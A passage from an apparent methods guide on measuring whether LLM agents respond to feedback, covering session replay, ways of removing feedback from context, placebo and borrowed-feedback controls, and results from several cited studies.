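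A restored environment can produce the same observations as the original and still differ in a file that no recorded action read. Saving a hash of the whole environment at each planned decision point would reveal such a difference.

### Fork, sample, discard

The test should not change the session. Ding and colleagues save the context at a chosen step, copy it, ask the model a question in the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. Asking the question in the session itself would have added it and the answer to the context for every later measurement.

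A feedback test should use a new copy of the decision point for every sample. For a one-step replay, this means sending the same text again. In a continued replay, each copy also needs its own files, database and memory store to keep the samples independent.

### Choosing the decision points

The tester should choose the decision points before looking at the agent's behaviour, or draw them at random. Picking the moment when the agent seemed to change its behaviour after a complaint causes two errors.

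Chance can make an altered comment seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the agent asks for a receipt half the time, whatever the supervisor writes. If the tester picks only requests where the agent asked, the recorded rate is 100%. Replays with altered comments give 50%, so the alteration seems to have had a large effect. The tester can avoid this error by comparing those replays with replays of the unaltered history, which also give 50%.

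The other error remains even with fresh samples. Suppose the comments raise the rate by 40 points at five of the twenty requests and have no effect at the other fifteen, so the average effect is 10 points. A tester who looks for visible changes will mostly pick from those five and report an effect close to 40 points. That figure is correct for the chosen requests but about four times the session average.

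Existing studies use simple rules to choose where to fork a session. *The Replay Gap* forks each run at 30% and 70% of its length. Ding and colleagues space their positions evenly through most sessions and add some just before and after each context compaction. They wrote down the positions for their main comparison before collecting data and published a hash of the plan. They note that the hash shows the plan has not changed but does not show when they wrote it.

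The rule for choosing decision points must not depend on the action under study. In one part of ReplayRCA, a supervising model reviews each run before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. That suits a study of supervision, but in the refund test the same rule would select only requests where the agent had already decided to pay or to send a message. Choosing every third request as it arrives avoids this problem.

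To select for stable behaviour, Canale and Soulis kept failed runs only if at most 20% of unaltered replays succeeded, and successful runs only if at least 80% did. This left 103 of 143 runs. A similar filter in a feedback test would discard the requests where the agent is least consistent across replays, and feedback may matter most there.

### Natural decisions or a standard question

At a natural decision point, the agent faces the choice that came up in the session, so the result concerns the behaviour the operator cares about. But if the comments have a larger effect at request 15 than at request 5, the tester can't tell whether the feedback had built up or the laptop request left more room for feedback to affect the choice.

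A standard probe avoids this by asking the agent the same question at several positions, each time in a copy of the session. In the refund case, the probe could be an invented customer who wants $60 back for a kettle and gives no order number. However, the agent may treat the probe differently from real work. Ding and colleagues introduce their questions by telling the model to set the coding task aside, which could also lead it to set aside feedback about that task. A probe that looks like the next customer's message reduces this risk.

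Their results also show why a probe cannot replace natural decisions. Four Anthropic models broke a simple formatting instruction more often after a real coding session than after filler text. But when three models continued recorded tasks, their next tool call was more accurate after a real session of the same kind than after an unrelated one. Ding and colleagues attribute the gain to task details in the context, such as file paths. For a feedback test, natural decision points should supply the main estimate, and a probe can show whether the effect grows over the session.

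### What an incomplete log does to the result

Suppose a tester records sessions in March, and the agent asks for a receipt at request 15 in 80% of them. The provider updates the model in April. In May, the agent asks for the receipt in 55% of unaltered replays and 50% of replays with neutral comments. The comments therefore account for 5 points, and the update for the other 25. Comparing the neutral replays directly with the March sessions would wrongly attribute all 30 points to the comments. Even the 5-point difference reflects the new model's response to a history that the old model generated.

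A compaction summary can cause the opposite error, hiding a real effect. Anthropic's default instructions for one form of compaction call for including failed approaches and user preferences, so a summary written after request 11 might include the supervisor's preference for receipts. In the server-side version, described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, the model no longer receives any message from before the summary. A tester who then neutralizes the first eleven comments changes nothing the model reads, so the rate stays near 80% and the comments appear to have had no effect.

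Anthropic's summary is readable, so the tester can find and edit the sentence that contains the feedback. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning, and nobody outside the company can check whether it contains the feedback or remove it. It is safest to turn compaction off for test sessions or to choose decision points before the first summary. Otherwise, the tester can keep the full messages and have the model write new summaries from both the altered and the unaltered history. Those summaries vary, so several are needed from each history.

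### Checklist

1. Write down the rule for choosing decision points, and the random seed if there is one, before recording.
2. Save the complete request and response at every step, with the model identifier, settings and date.
3. Save memory files, retrieved documents and reports of server-side deletions. Turn compaction off if possible.
4. Replace services whose effects nobody can undo with simulated ones.
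5. Restore the environment, and compare every observation with the log before changing anything.
6. Replay the unaltered history first. Across many decision points, the recorded actions should be about as frequent as the same actions in the replays. If they aren't, look for a changed model or a missing part of the context.
7. Treat hidden reasoning the same way in the altered and unaltered versions.
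8. Search the edited context, including summaries and memory, for remaining traces of the feedback.
9. Run the altered and unaltered replays in the same period, in mixed order, with a new copy for each sample.

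## Removing the feedback from the history

After restoring request 15, the tester removes the supervisor's fourteen comments from the context and samples again. The result depends on how the tester removes them, because each method also changes something other than the feedback. In the refund example, suppose deleting the comments lowers the rate at which the agent asks for a receipt from 0.80 to 0.46. Replacing them with neutral acknowledgements lowers it to 0.50, as before, and using a fresh session lowers it to 0.40. The comments then seem to add 0.34, 0.30 or 0.40, depending on the method.

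### What else each removal changes

| Removal | What the agent still sees | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the comments | All the requests and its own replies | The context is shorter, the remaining messages move closer together, and any facts in the comments are gone |
| Replace each comment with a neutral acknowledgement | The requests, its replies and a message where each comment was | Facts in the comments are gone, and the agent may take the acknowledgement for approval |
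| Delete each reply together with its comment | The requests | The context is much shorter, the agent can't see what it did, and old requests look unanswered |
| Delete only the agent's replies | The requests and the comments | The comments refer to replies that the agent can't see, and it has no earlier wording to copy |
| Start afresh | The pending request | The context is very short, and every fact and example from the session is gone |

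Deleting only the agent's replies shows how much of its behaviour comes from imitating them. This is a useful comparison, but it can't test for adaptation by itself because the feedback stays in the history.

The form of the feedback limits which removal methods a tester can use. A tester can delete a supervisor's comment if it is a separate message. A compiler error usually arrives as the result of a tool call, and many model interfaces reject a call that has no result, so the tester has to replace the error with other text. Under every method, both versions should keep any facts from the comments, such as the $50 receipt rule. The system prompt is one place to put them.

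### Why deletion and acknowledgement can disagree

Deleting the comments tests their effect against silence, while replacing them with acknowledgements tests it against messages that contain no judgement. In the example, the agent asks for a receipt slightly more often after acknowledgements (0.50) than after silence (0.46).

Regular messages from a supervisor may make the agent more careful, whatever the messages contain. The agent may also read "Noted" as consent. Many of its recorded replies ask for a receipt, so consent to those replies would encourage it to ask again. Deleting fourteen comments also shortens the context and brings the old requests closer to the new one, which could matter too. Or the difference may be due to chance, because with 200 samples of each, the results from two identical versions would differ by 0.04 or more over 40% of the time.

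To help separate these explanations, the tester can also replace each comment with text that no supervisor would write, such as a ticket number from the shop's software, padded to the length of the acknowledgement. If the rate stays at 0.46, the cause is probably something about the supervisor's messages other than their length or position. If it rises to 0.50, length or position is the more likely cause. Trying two or three wordings of the acknowledgement shows whether the agent treats one of them as approval.

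If the difference persists, the tester should report both effects, 0.34 relative to silence and 0.30 relative to a neutral message. The comparison with silence is relevant to an operator who might stop commenting, while the comparison with a neutral message is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent responds to criticism.

### Separating the copied action from the verdict on it

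Feedback usually arrives directly after the action it evaluates, so a test has to separate the effect of the feedback from the agent's tendency to repeat its own actions. Gumaan did this for failed tool calls by splitting the change in log-probability into two parts.

Let *C* be the context before the call, *a*× the call that fails, *o*× the error that comes back and *o*∅ Gumaan's neutral result, which reads "Call recorded." The two parts are then:

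Δ_copy = log π(*a*× | *C* ⊕ (*a*×, *o*∅)) − log π(*a*× | *C*)

Δ_meaning = log π(*a*× | *C* ⊕ (*a*×, *o*×)) − log π(*a*× | *C* ⊕ (*a*×, *o*∅))

Δ_copy is the effect of having the call in the transcript with no verdict attached. Δ_meaning is the effect of marking the call as failed. Their sum is the whole change from before the attempt to after the error, because the term with the neutral result cancels:

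Δ_copy + Δ_meaning = log π(*a*× | *C* ⊕ (*a*×, *o*×)) − log π(*a*× | *C*)

Gumaan calls the negative of this sum the *corrective gain*. It is positive if recording the failure makes the failed call less likely, which is what agent designers intend. Gumaan fixed the failing calls in advance and had each model score their exact text, so the measurements contain no sampling noise and every model scored the same calls.

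The corrective gain was negative for all six models. On average, the log-probability of repeating the failed call rose by 17.38 nats (natural-log units). This total is large because it adds up over every token in the call. Per token, the rise was 1.03 nats, which multiplies the probability by 2.8.

The copying part was 14.50 nats, or 83% of the total. The meaning part was about 2.84 nats and had the wrong sign, so marking the call as failed made a repeat slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this happens because an error message has to include the tool name and the argument again.

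In a second test, three of the models had to repair faulty Python programs, with the interpreter's error output as feedback. The feedback had an effect in the right direction, but a weak one. For one model with 360 million parameters, including the faulty program in the history raised that program's log-probability by 71.02 nats, and including the error lowered it by 0.67. The model was responding to the feedback, but copying hid the response almost completely. Copying's share of the total is 101% here, which is another reason to report the two effects themselves.

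"Call recorded." is shorter than an error message, which could affect the split, so Gumaan repeated the tool-call test with a neutral result padded to the same length. The copying part was then 16.64 nats and the meaning part 2.43. These add up to more than 17.38, so they can't come from exactly the same set of calls, but copying accounts for most of the total in both versions. It also does when a report of success replaces the neutral text as the reference.

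Only Δ_meaning measures the effect of the feedback. A plain before-and-after comparison would credit the error message with all 17.38 nats.

The same arithmetic gives a different result for the refund agent. Replacing a fresh session (0.40) with the recorded history and neutral acknowledgements (0.50) raises the log-probability of asking for a receipt by 0.22 nats. Restoring the real comments (0.80) raises it by another 0.47, so the comments account for about two thirds of the total increase. The 0.22 is not purely an effect of copying, however, because the fresh session also lacks the earlier customers' requests.

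Gumaan's largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents. Within each model family, the larger model copied less. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan therefore uses the line to describe a trend and makes no prediction from it. The 83% figure does not carry over to a large model, but a tester can use the same method if the model's provider supplies token probabilities. Without them, the tester can estimate both parts by sampling and counting how often the agent repeats the call, although this fails when repeats are very rare.

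### Deleting the failed step

Removing a failed call together with its error restores *C*, the context in which the agent chose that call, though it also leaves the agent no failed call to copy.

Gumaan tested this by having a model with 0.5 billion parameters work through 24 office tasks, always choosing the most probable token. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action. When the software deleted each failed step from the transcript, 80% did. Deletion gave the model the same input that had led to the failure, and because it always chose the most probable token, it made the same mistake again. The model solved 42% of the tasks with the usual transcript and 33% with deletion, a difference that could be chance.

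Most agents sample their actions, so they would repeat themselves less reliably. They would still be drawing from the distribution that produced the failure.

Gumaan also tried replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, which kept the information but removed the wording. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 16%, though with 24 tasks the drop could also be due to chance. When the models only scored fixed calls, the same replacement removed 76% of the rise in log-probability.

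Deleting the last action and its feedback from a replay's history returns the agent to an earlier decision point, before it took that action. A test of feedback instead requires a case where the agent took the action but received no feedback.

Deleting a step from the context doesn't undo its effects on the environment. Suppose a command failed after writing half a file. If the tester deletes the step but keeps the restored disk, the agent finds a half-written file with no explanation. If the tester also rolls back the disk, the replay is identical to the earlier decision point. In the refund example, deleting the replies and the comments makes fourteen customers appear to be waiting, and the agent may answer one of them instead of the customer with the laptop.

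### Deleting the agent's own replies

A tester who removes replies and comments together needs to know how much the replies alone can affect the results. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measured this on 48 arithmetic word problems. Each problem arrived in four to nine messages, and the model replied to every message. Şenol compared how often the model solved the problem after the last message when the context kept its earlier replies and when it contained the same user messages without the replies, a version called the *fresh prefix*.

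| Model | With its own replies | Fresh prefix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 | 0.208 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 | 0.104 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 | 0.292 |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Counting each model's attempt at each problem separately, the answer was correct only with the fresh prefix in 34 cases and only with the full dialogue in 5. Mistral-7B tended to keep replying that it needed more information when its own replies were in the context, even after the last message had supplied that information.

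Nobody told these models whether their replies were right, so feedback can't explain the differences. If a tester deleted both the replies and a supervisor's comments and saw a 20-point change, deleting the replies could explain all of it.

Şenol does not attribute the differences to the content of the replies alone, because the fresh prefix is also shorter and puts the user's messages in different positions. Replacing each reply with a placeholder reduces this problem because it keeps the order of the turns. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares several ways to shorten the context, including replacing each reply with a placeholder, replacing it with a one-sentence summary, and keeping only the most recent exchange. The answers were often about as good with much less context. When the models could see their full replies, they sometimes repeated earlier answers instead of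 addressing the new question.

For a feedback test, one-sentence summaries have an advantage over placeholders because they preserve what the agent decided. The summary "Asked for a receipt" records what happened at request 4 without giving the agent a sentence to copy, though it may still encourage the agent to repeat the decision.

A tester can also edit one message at a time. Li and colleagues edited the model's replies this way in conversations that had gone badly. Most of these conversations were sensitive to some edit, but only at certain positions. If supervisors' comments work the same way, removing the comment on request 3 may change nothing even though removing the one on request 9 changes a great deal, so a null result at one position is weak evidence about the others.

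### Emptying the history

Starting afresh removes the most, and its results are the hardest to interpret because the agent loses the facts it needs as well as the feedback. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports a substantial drop in quality when the model saw only the latest message. In *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), an agent doing household tasks in a text simulation succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, but in only 22.0% when it kept just the system prompt and the four most recent messages. Keeping the agent's plan as well did not help (20.7%), which suggests that the agent was missing other things, such as earlier observations.

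In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy that adapts over repeated attempts at a task while its weights stay fixed. The policy stores past observations, movements, rewards and end-of-attempt signals in a memory. In simulation, its success rate rises from one attempt to the next. When they set this memory to zero, the success rate stayed near zero on both tasks they tried, adjusting a bottle and placing a cup.

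The policy does not depend entirely on feedback. In another experiment in the same paper, it started with no experience of earlier attempts and still succeeded about 55% of the time on the bottle task and 65% on the cup task. Zeroing the memory must therefore have removed more than the lessons of earlier attempts. It probably also erased the record of what the robot had just done in the current attempt.

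Shi and colleagues also froze the memory, so the policy kept receiving the history of its first attempt and nothing newer. Success rose once, when that history became available, and then stayed flat, which indicates that further improvement requires new experience. Freezing is a better control than zeroing because the policy still gets a memory of the usual kind. But freezing the memory also withheld new observations and movements, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the new rewards.

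**Choosing experiments without the results.** In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models choose which candidates to test next in seven search problems, such as finding good conditions for a chemical reaction. After each round, the prompt listed every candidate tested so far and its result. One version of the agent also had a statistical tool that learned from the results and ranked the untested candidates.

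To test the list's effect, they removed it and kept the tool. They also had to switch off the tool's filters, which let the agent include or exclude certain kinds of candidate, because without the list the agent couldn't see which filters it had already used and kept applying the same ones. Because this changed two things at once, they tested each change separately with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

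The table below reports novelty, which is the fraction of a proposed candidate's components that differ from the nearest candidate already tested, minus the same fraction for a random choice. The standard agent's novelty was between −0.36 and −0.23, so its proposals stayed much closer to tested candidates than random choices would. The ranges are 95% intervals, for prompts that named the real chemicals.

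| Change to the agent | Change in novelty |
|---|---|
| List removed, filters off | +0.04 to +0.06 |
| List removed, filters on | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| List kept, filters off | −0.00 to +0.01 |

Removing the list therefore caused nearly all of the change. The agent explored more, though it still stayed closer to old candidates than random choice would. Its overall performance did not clearly change. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, removing both the list and the filters changed the score by between −0.06 and +0.02.

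The list contained both the agent's earlier choices and their results, and only the results are feedback. Akke and colleagues argue that the models cluster their proposals around whatever candidates are in the context. If so, the names of the old candidates may have mattered more than their scores, which would also explain why shuffling the scores while leaving the candidates in place made little difference in an earlier study. The no-history agent also still received feedback indirectly, because the statistical tool learned from every result. The experiment therefore tests the effect of reading the raw record. Removing the feedback altogether would have required keeping new results from the tool as well.

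A tester can remove the history and give the agent a summary of the task state instead. In a second study, Şenol used conversations of 100 messages that tracked things like stock in several warehouses. From message 21 onwards, three models answered about 10% of questions correctly with the full history, and 65% to 71% with a correct summary of the current state instead. The summary shortened the context, removed the earlier replies and supplied correct facts, so the study can't show which of these helped.

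In the refund test, such a summary could list which customers had received money and which had sent receipts, but leave out every comment on the agent's conduct. A good summary can improve an agent's decisions even without the comments, so a fair comparison would give both versions the same summary and add the comments to only one.

### Traces that remain in the record

When a message is deleted from the history, the text the agent wrote after reading it remains. Mehta and Datta encountered this problem while studying plans, but it applies equally to feedback.

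Their method, *replay pairing*, starts with an agent that writes a plan early in a task. They then replay the recorded run in two versions, one with the request for a plan and the agent's answer, and one without them. Both versions contain the same observations and the same responses from the agent. Before each action, they compare the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally before writing a response:

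contrast = 1 − cos(*h*_with, *h*_without)

The contrast is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. For Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks, the average contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The plan seems to lose most of its influence within one step.

At least part of the drop may have another explanation. The agent could see the plan when it wrote its next response, and the line of reasoning in that response may repeat parts of the plan. By the second action, both versions of the history include that response, so the version without the plan may still contain some of it. The shared text also grows with each step, which makes the two versions more alike even if the response repeats none of the plan. Mehta and Datta can't separate these causes, and they don't conclude that the model forgot the plan.

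An older set of runs on a question-answering task had a more obvious leak. The software requested the plan and the first action in a single response, then copied that whole response into the version meant to omit the plan. The contrast also fell between the first and second measurements, but Mehta and Datta excluded these runs from their evidence.

Leakage is more likely with models that reason at length before acting, because they restate the plan as they work. A tester who strips out the reasoning must strip it from both versions. When Mehta and Datta stripped it only from the version without the plan, the contrast in one middle layer was 0.0199 before the plan had appeared. The two versions should have been identical at that point, and in the main experiment the contrast there was below 0.00000001. In five pairs where the reasoning was stripped from both versions, the difference before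 the plan was zero. The software that produced those pairs no longer exists, so their contrasts after the plan are weak evidence.

The check at an early decision point also works for a test that measures only actions. At request 1 the supervisor has not yet commented, so the agent should ask for a receipt at the same rate in the altered and unaltered versions, apart from sampling noise. If the rates differ by more than that, the editing procedure is changing something other than the comments.

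Error messages can leave traces of actions in the same way. Python's error output quotes the line that failed, so a tester who deletes a faulty command but keeps the error may leave part of the command in the context. In Gumaan's tests, an error message that quoted the failed call made a repeat of that call 0.71 nats more likely than a message that didn't quote it.

In the refund session, the agent's reply to request 9 might read, "My supervisor has asked for receipts, so please send yours." The agent can still learn of the complaint from this reply after the tester neutralizes the comments. To measure the direct effect with the replies as recorded, the tester should keep the sentence, because its influence counts as an effect through earlier actions. To find out how the agent behaves with no knowledge of the complaints, the tester has to shorten the reply to "Please send your receipt" and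 make the same change in the version with the real comments.

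## Replacing the feedback: shuffled, borrowed, random and reversed

Replacing the supervisor's comments with neutral acknowledgements removes the comments' tone and every mention of receipts along with the judgments. A companion test therefore keeps realistic comments in the context and breaks only their connection to what the agent did. These comments, called *placebo feedback*, match the real ones in form and amount.

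In the refund example, suppose the tester replaces the fourteen comments with fourteen that the same supervisor wrote in another session. The agent then asks for a receipt at request 15 in 55% of samples, compared with 80% after the real comments and 50% after neutral acknowledgements. Most of the effect disappears, even though the agent still reads complaints about receipts.

Many studies of feedback measure whether an agent eventually succeeds, and there another attempt can help even without feedback. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

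1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.2, four attempts raise the success rate from 20% to 59%. *Blind resampling* controls for this by having the model attempt the original task afresh each time, without seeing its earlier attempts or any feedback. The comparison is fair only if the model gets the same number of attempts with and without feedback. A continued replay that scores the final result needs this control, but a one-step replay doesn't, because it samples a single action.

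### What each replacement keeps and destroys

| Replacement | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the session's own comments | Every comment, the number of complaints and the total length | The link between each comment and the reply it judged, and the order of the comments |
| Borrow comments from another session | The supervisor's style and a realistic sequence of praise and complaints | Any dependence on this session's replies |
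| Draw the verdicts at random | The format and, if the tester sets it, the share of complaints | Any dependence on the replies, and any trend over the session |
| Reverse each verdict | The dependence on the replies | The direction of the judgment |
| Give a bare instruction to retry | The news that the attempt failed, and the extra attempt | The explanation of what went wrong, and most of the text |

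Shuffled feedback matches the real feedback most closely, but some complaints will usually still follow replies that deserved one. If five of the fourteen comments are complaints, a random shuffle leaves an average of 1.8 complaints after those replies. Only about 6% of shuffles leave none, and choosing one of those would make the feedback systematically wrong instead of unrelated, because every complaint would follow a reply that the supervisor had accepted. It is better to average over many random shuffles.

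Shuffled comments can still reveal what the supervisor wants. "You paid without a receipt" is false after a reply that asked for one, but the agent can still learn from it that receipts matter. The tester can avoid this by having the supervisor write only "Good" or "Not good enough" throughout the original session. The agent can then learn the rule only by noticing which replies got which verdict, and shuffling removes that information.

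Random verdicts should include the same share of complaints as the original feedback, because a fair coin would produce about seven complaints instead of five. A tester can also randomize or negate numerical rewards.

Each verdict in reversed feedback still depends on what the agent did, so reversed feedback is not a placebo. Its advantage is that an agent that follows the verdicts should change in a known direction, asking for receipts less often than it does after neutral comments. A rate well below 0.50 would therefore be hard to attribute to the number or length of the messages. A rate that stays near 0.50 is ambiguous, because the agent may be ignoring all feedback or just a supervisor who objects to receipts that the shop's policy requires.

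A bare instruction to retry isn't a placebo either, because the agent still learns from it that its attempt failed. Comparing it with full feedback measures the value of the explanation, but not how the agent responds to being told it failed.

### Borrowed feedback and the yoked control

Animal psychologists have used borrowed feedback for decades. In a *yoked control* design, one animal's responses determine when a shock or reward arrives. A second animal receives the same shocks or rewards at the same moments, whatever it does.

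The best-known use of the design followed an accidental finding. According to *From helplessness to controllability*, two students at the University of Pennsylvania found that dogs which had been through 64 pairings of a tone with a shock later failed to escape shocks by jumping over a small hurdle, which other dogs learned to do easily. Seligman and Maier looked for the cause with a three-group design, described in *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans*. One group could escape the shocks, a yoked group received the same number, duration and pattern of shocks but could not escape them, and the last group received none. Because both shocked groups received the same shocks, a difference between them shows the effect of control. The refund test has the same structure, with real comments, borrowed comments and no comments.

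A yoked control can itself affect learning. *Metaplasticity and behavior* reviews experiments in which rats received shocks to a leg. Rats that had been able to control the shocks later learned faster than rats with no earlier shocks, while yoked rats failed to learn even when the shocks became controllable. An agent that receives fourteen comments that don't fit its replies might similarly come to disregard the supervisor. The gap between results with real and borrowed comments would then include harm done by the borrowed ones, which is one reason to test neutral acknowledgements as well.

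The design also has a known bias when individuals differ. Suppose rewards only make animals more active, by an amount equal to the animal's sensitivity times the number of rewards, and no animal learns which response earned them. More sensitive animals respond more, so they earn more. If two animals have sensitivities of 1 and 3 and earn 10 and 30 rewards, their activity is 10 and 90, an average of 50. Partners drawn at random from the same population also have an average sensitivity of 2 and receive an average of 20 rewards, but their rewards don't depend on their sensitivity, so their average activity is 40. This difference could be mistaken for evidence that the animals that earned their rewards had learned which response produced them.

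To deal with such differences, researchers in the rat experiments adjusted the shock so that it produced an equally strong leg movement in every animal, and checked that the groups performed alike at the start of testing. *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* (2026) removes differences between individuals by yoking each mouse to itself. Every eighth press of one lever produced a shock. The researchers recorded the timing of these shocks, then gave the same mouse shocks with that timing while it had access to another lever, regardless of what it did.

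A replay resembles this last design, because the same model reads the real and the borrowed comments next to the same replies. The bias can return when a tester averages over many sessions. Sessions in which the agent pays freely attract more complaints, and the agent may respond more strongly to each complaint in those sessions. The real comments would then put the most complaints in the sessions where each one has the largest effect, while comments borrowed from randomly chosen sessions would not. Borrowing from a session with the same number of complaints prevents this bias.

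Yoking leaves another difference in place. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* discusses experiments that reward animals such as pigeons for varying their responses. An animal that repeats itself goes unrewarded, and a lack of reward is known to make behaviour more variable. A yoked animal can repeat itself and still be rewarded. The review concludes that yoking controls for intermittent and delayed rewards, but not for the variability that comes from going unrewarded. In the refund case, the real supervisor objects every time the agent pays without a receipt, whereas borrowed comments object to some of these payments and accept others, so the feedback loses its consistency as well as its accuracy.

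### What the 0.55 adds

Borrowed comments divide the direct effect of the supervisor's comments into two parts:

0.80 − 0.50 = (0.80 − 0.55) + (0.55 − 0.50)

The agent's response to comments on its own replies accounts for 0.25, and the presence of this supervisor's comments, from any session, accounts for 0.05. With 200 samples of each version, two identical versions would differ by 0.05 or more about a third of the time, so the true value of the smaller effect may be zero, but 0.25 is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

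This makes some explanations of the 0.30 unlikely. If the agent had become stricter merely because a critical supervisor was present, or because the word "receipt" appeared often, borrowed comments should have had nearly the same effect as real ones.

The 0.25 could still be too low or too high. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a study of educational games, notes that support chosen for one learner may happen to suit another. Borrowed complaints can likewise happen to fit the replies they follow, which would make the 0.25 an underestimate. It would be an overestimate if the agent detected that the comments were wrong and stopped relying on the supervisor.

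To check for coincidental matches, the tester can borrow comments from many sessions and count how many complaints happen to follow a payment without a receipt. If the agent asks for receipts more often when more complaints match, it is probably using the link between comment and reply. The tester should also remove names and amounts from both the real and the borrowed comments, because a complaint about a kettle that nobody in this session bought would reveal the substitution.

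### An early test with random feedback

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to write programs in up to three attempts. After each failed attempt, the model saw the results of running its program on some test cases. To test whether the trained models used these results, the paper replaced the results with those from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. It called this random feedback, but by the definitions above it is borrowed.

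Without useful feedback, the trained models repaired far fewer of their errors. A single run was less likely to end in a correct program, and this drop grew with the number of attempts allowed. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues infer that the models were trying a series of different programs, some of which happened to be right.

They also compared three attempts with feedback to three independent attempts. Before the training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 10.5% of the test problems with feedback and 11.8% with independent attempts. Afterwards, it solved 16.0% with feedback and 9.7% with independent attempts. For the larger model, the advantage of feedback grew from 1.2 points to 9.8. The gain from feedback therefore depends on a model's training, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

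### The density-matched placebo

Feedback from an unrelated problem differs from real feedback in many ways. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, built a placebo that removes much less. Their models read a programming problem and wrote tests for it, and the score was the percentage of faulty programs that the tests caught. The faulty programs were real submissions that had failed the problem. The procedure was as follows:

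1. The model proposes up to three tests.
2. The software runs them on half of the faulty programs and records which programs each test input catches.
3. With real feedback, the model sees its earlier inputs, a code name for each program that an input caught, and the code names of programs still uncaught. It never sees the programs themselves.
4. With placebo feedback, the template, the number of rounds and the size of the history stay the same. So do the total number of programs caught and the two largest counts for single inputs. The software then reassigns the inputs and code names at random.
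5. The model writes more tests, receives feedback once more and writes a final set.
6. The software selects at most three tests and discards any on which programs known to be accepted disagree. It scores the rest on the other half of the faulty programs. The two halves then swap roles.

For example, if one input caught programs 4, 7 and 9 and another caught program 2, the placebo might credit the first input with program 5 and the second with programs 3, 8 and 11. This falsifies only the link between input and fault. The feedback still shows four programs caught, three of them by one input, which is why Liang and colleagues call the placebo *density-matched*.

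The experiments tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, first on 114 "external" tasks and later on 138 held-out ones. The table gives the percentage of faulty programs caught.

| Tasks and model | Independent attempts | Placebo | Real | Real minus placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External, Qwen2.5 | 23.63 | 17.38 | 17.51 | +0.13 (−1.56 to +1.80) |
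| External, Qwen3.5 | 21.18 | 24.42 | 23.92 | −0.50 (−2.13 to +1.08) |
| Held-out, Qwen2.5 | 42.42 | 31.03 | 33.01 | +1.99 (+0.08 to +3.88) |
| Held-out, Qwen3.5 | 49.91 | 54.37 | 54.66 | +0.28 (−1.41 to +2.03) |

On the external tasks, the older model did about 6 points worse with real feedback and the newer one did nearly 3 points better. The placebo produced almost the same changes, so they can't come from knowing which input caught which program. Format errors probably explain much of the older model's loss. In the later rounds, only about a quarter of its replies were in a readable format, whether the feedback was real or false, compared with about 80% of the newer model's.

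Liang and colleagues designed the placebo after they had run the real feedback on the external tasks, so they treat that comparison as post hoc. For the held-out tasks, they decided in advance that real and placebo feedback would count as equivalent if the whole interval for the difference between them lay between −2 and +2 points, and that real feedback would count as better if the whole interval lay above +2. Neither model met either condition. The interval for Qwen2.5 excludes zero but extends well below and above +2, and the interval for Qwen3.5 misses equivalence by 0.03 points.

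Even this second experiment departed from its original plan, which required 20 faulty programs per task. Too few tasks qualified, so Liang and colleagues lowered the requirement to 18 before they ran the models.

They also checked whether the 1.99 points came from the number of usable tests. With real feedback, Qwen2.5 produced slightly more of them, 0.84 per round against 0.79. When they kept equal numbers from both versions, the differences became −0.30 for Qwen2.5 and +0.78 for Qwen3.5, and both intervals included zero. But producing more usable tests may be one way feedback helps. If so, equalizing the numbers removes part of the effect.

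The result applies only to a narrow part of the feedback, because both versions include the number of programs the model has caught, and the model may well respond to that number.

### Code repair with small models

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated the parts of the feedback differently. The study covers 290 task-model units, each pairing a Python task with one of three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) that had already failed it eight times. Each version, or *arm*, of the experiment gave the model four more attempts. A unit counted as solved if at least one of these attempts passed both the public tests and a second set of tests never shown in a prompt. İşcan ran five arms and later added a sixth, in which the model received only the instruction to retry.

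| What the model saw besides the task | Units solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Instruction to write a corrected solution (added later) | 23 |
| Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| Its failing code and the instruction | 8 |
| Failing code, the instruction and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Failing code, the instruction and generic bullet points | 11 |

The generic bullet points are the placebo. They state general requirements with no task-specific detail, and there are as many of them as there are failed tests. The prompts were also almost equally long, averaging 1,476 characters with the placebo and 1,483 with the real tests. In every round, both arms showed the same failing program, which came from the arm with failed tests only, so the comparison holds the earlier attempt fixed, as a one-step replay does. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the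 real and placebo versions developed their own histories after the first round, so the difference between them is a total effect.

The models solved 22 units only with the failed tests and 7 only with the placebo, a net advantage of 15 units, or about 5 percentage points, for the failed tests (*p* = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). However, a failed test also shows what the program should return for a particular input, which the placebo doesn't. The advantage therefore combines the response to criticism with the benefit of extra information about the task.

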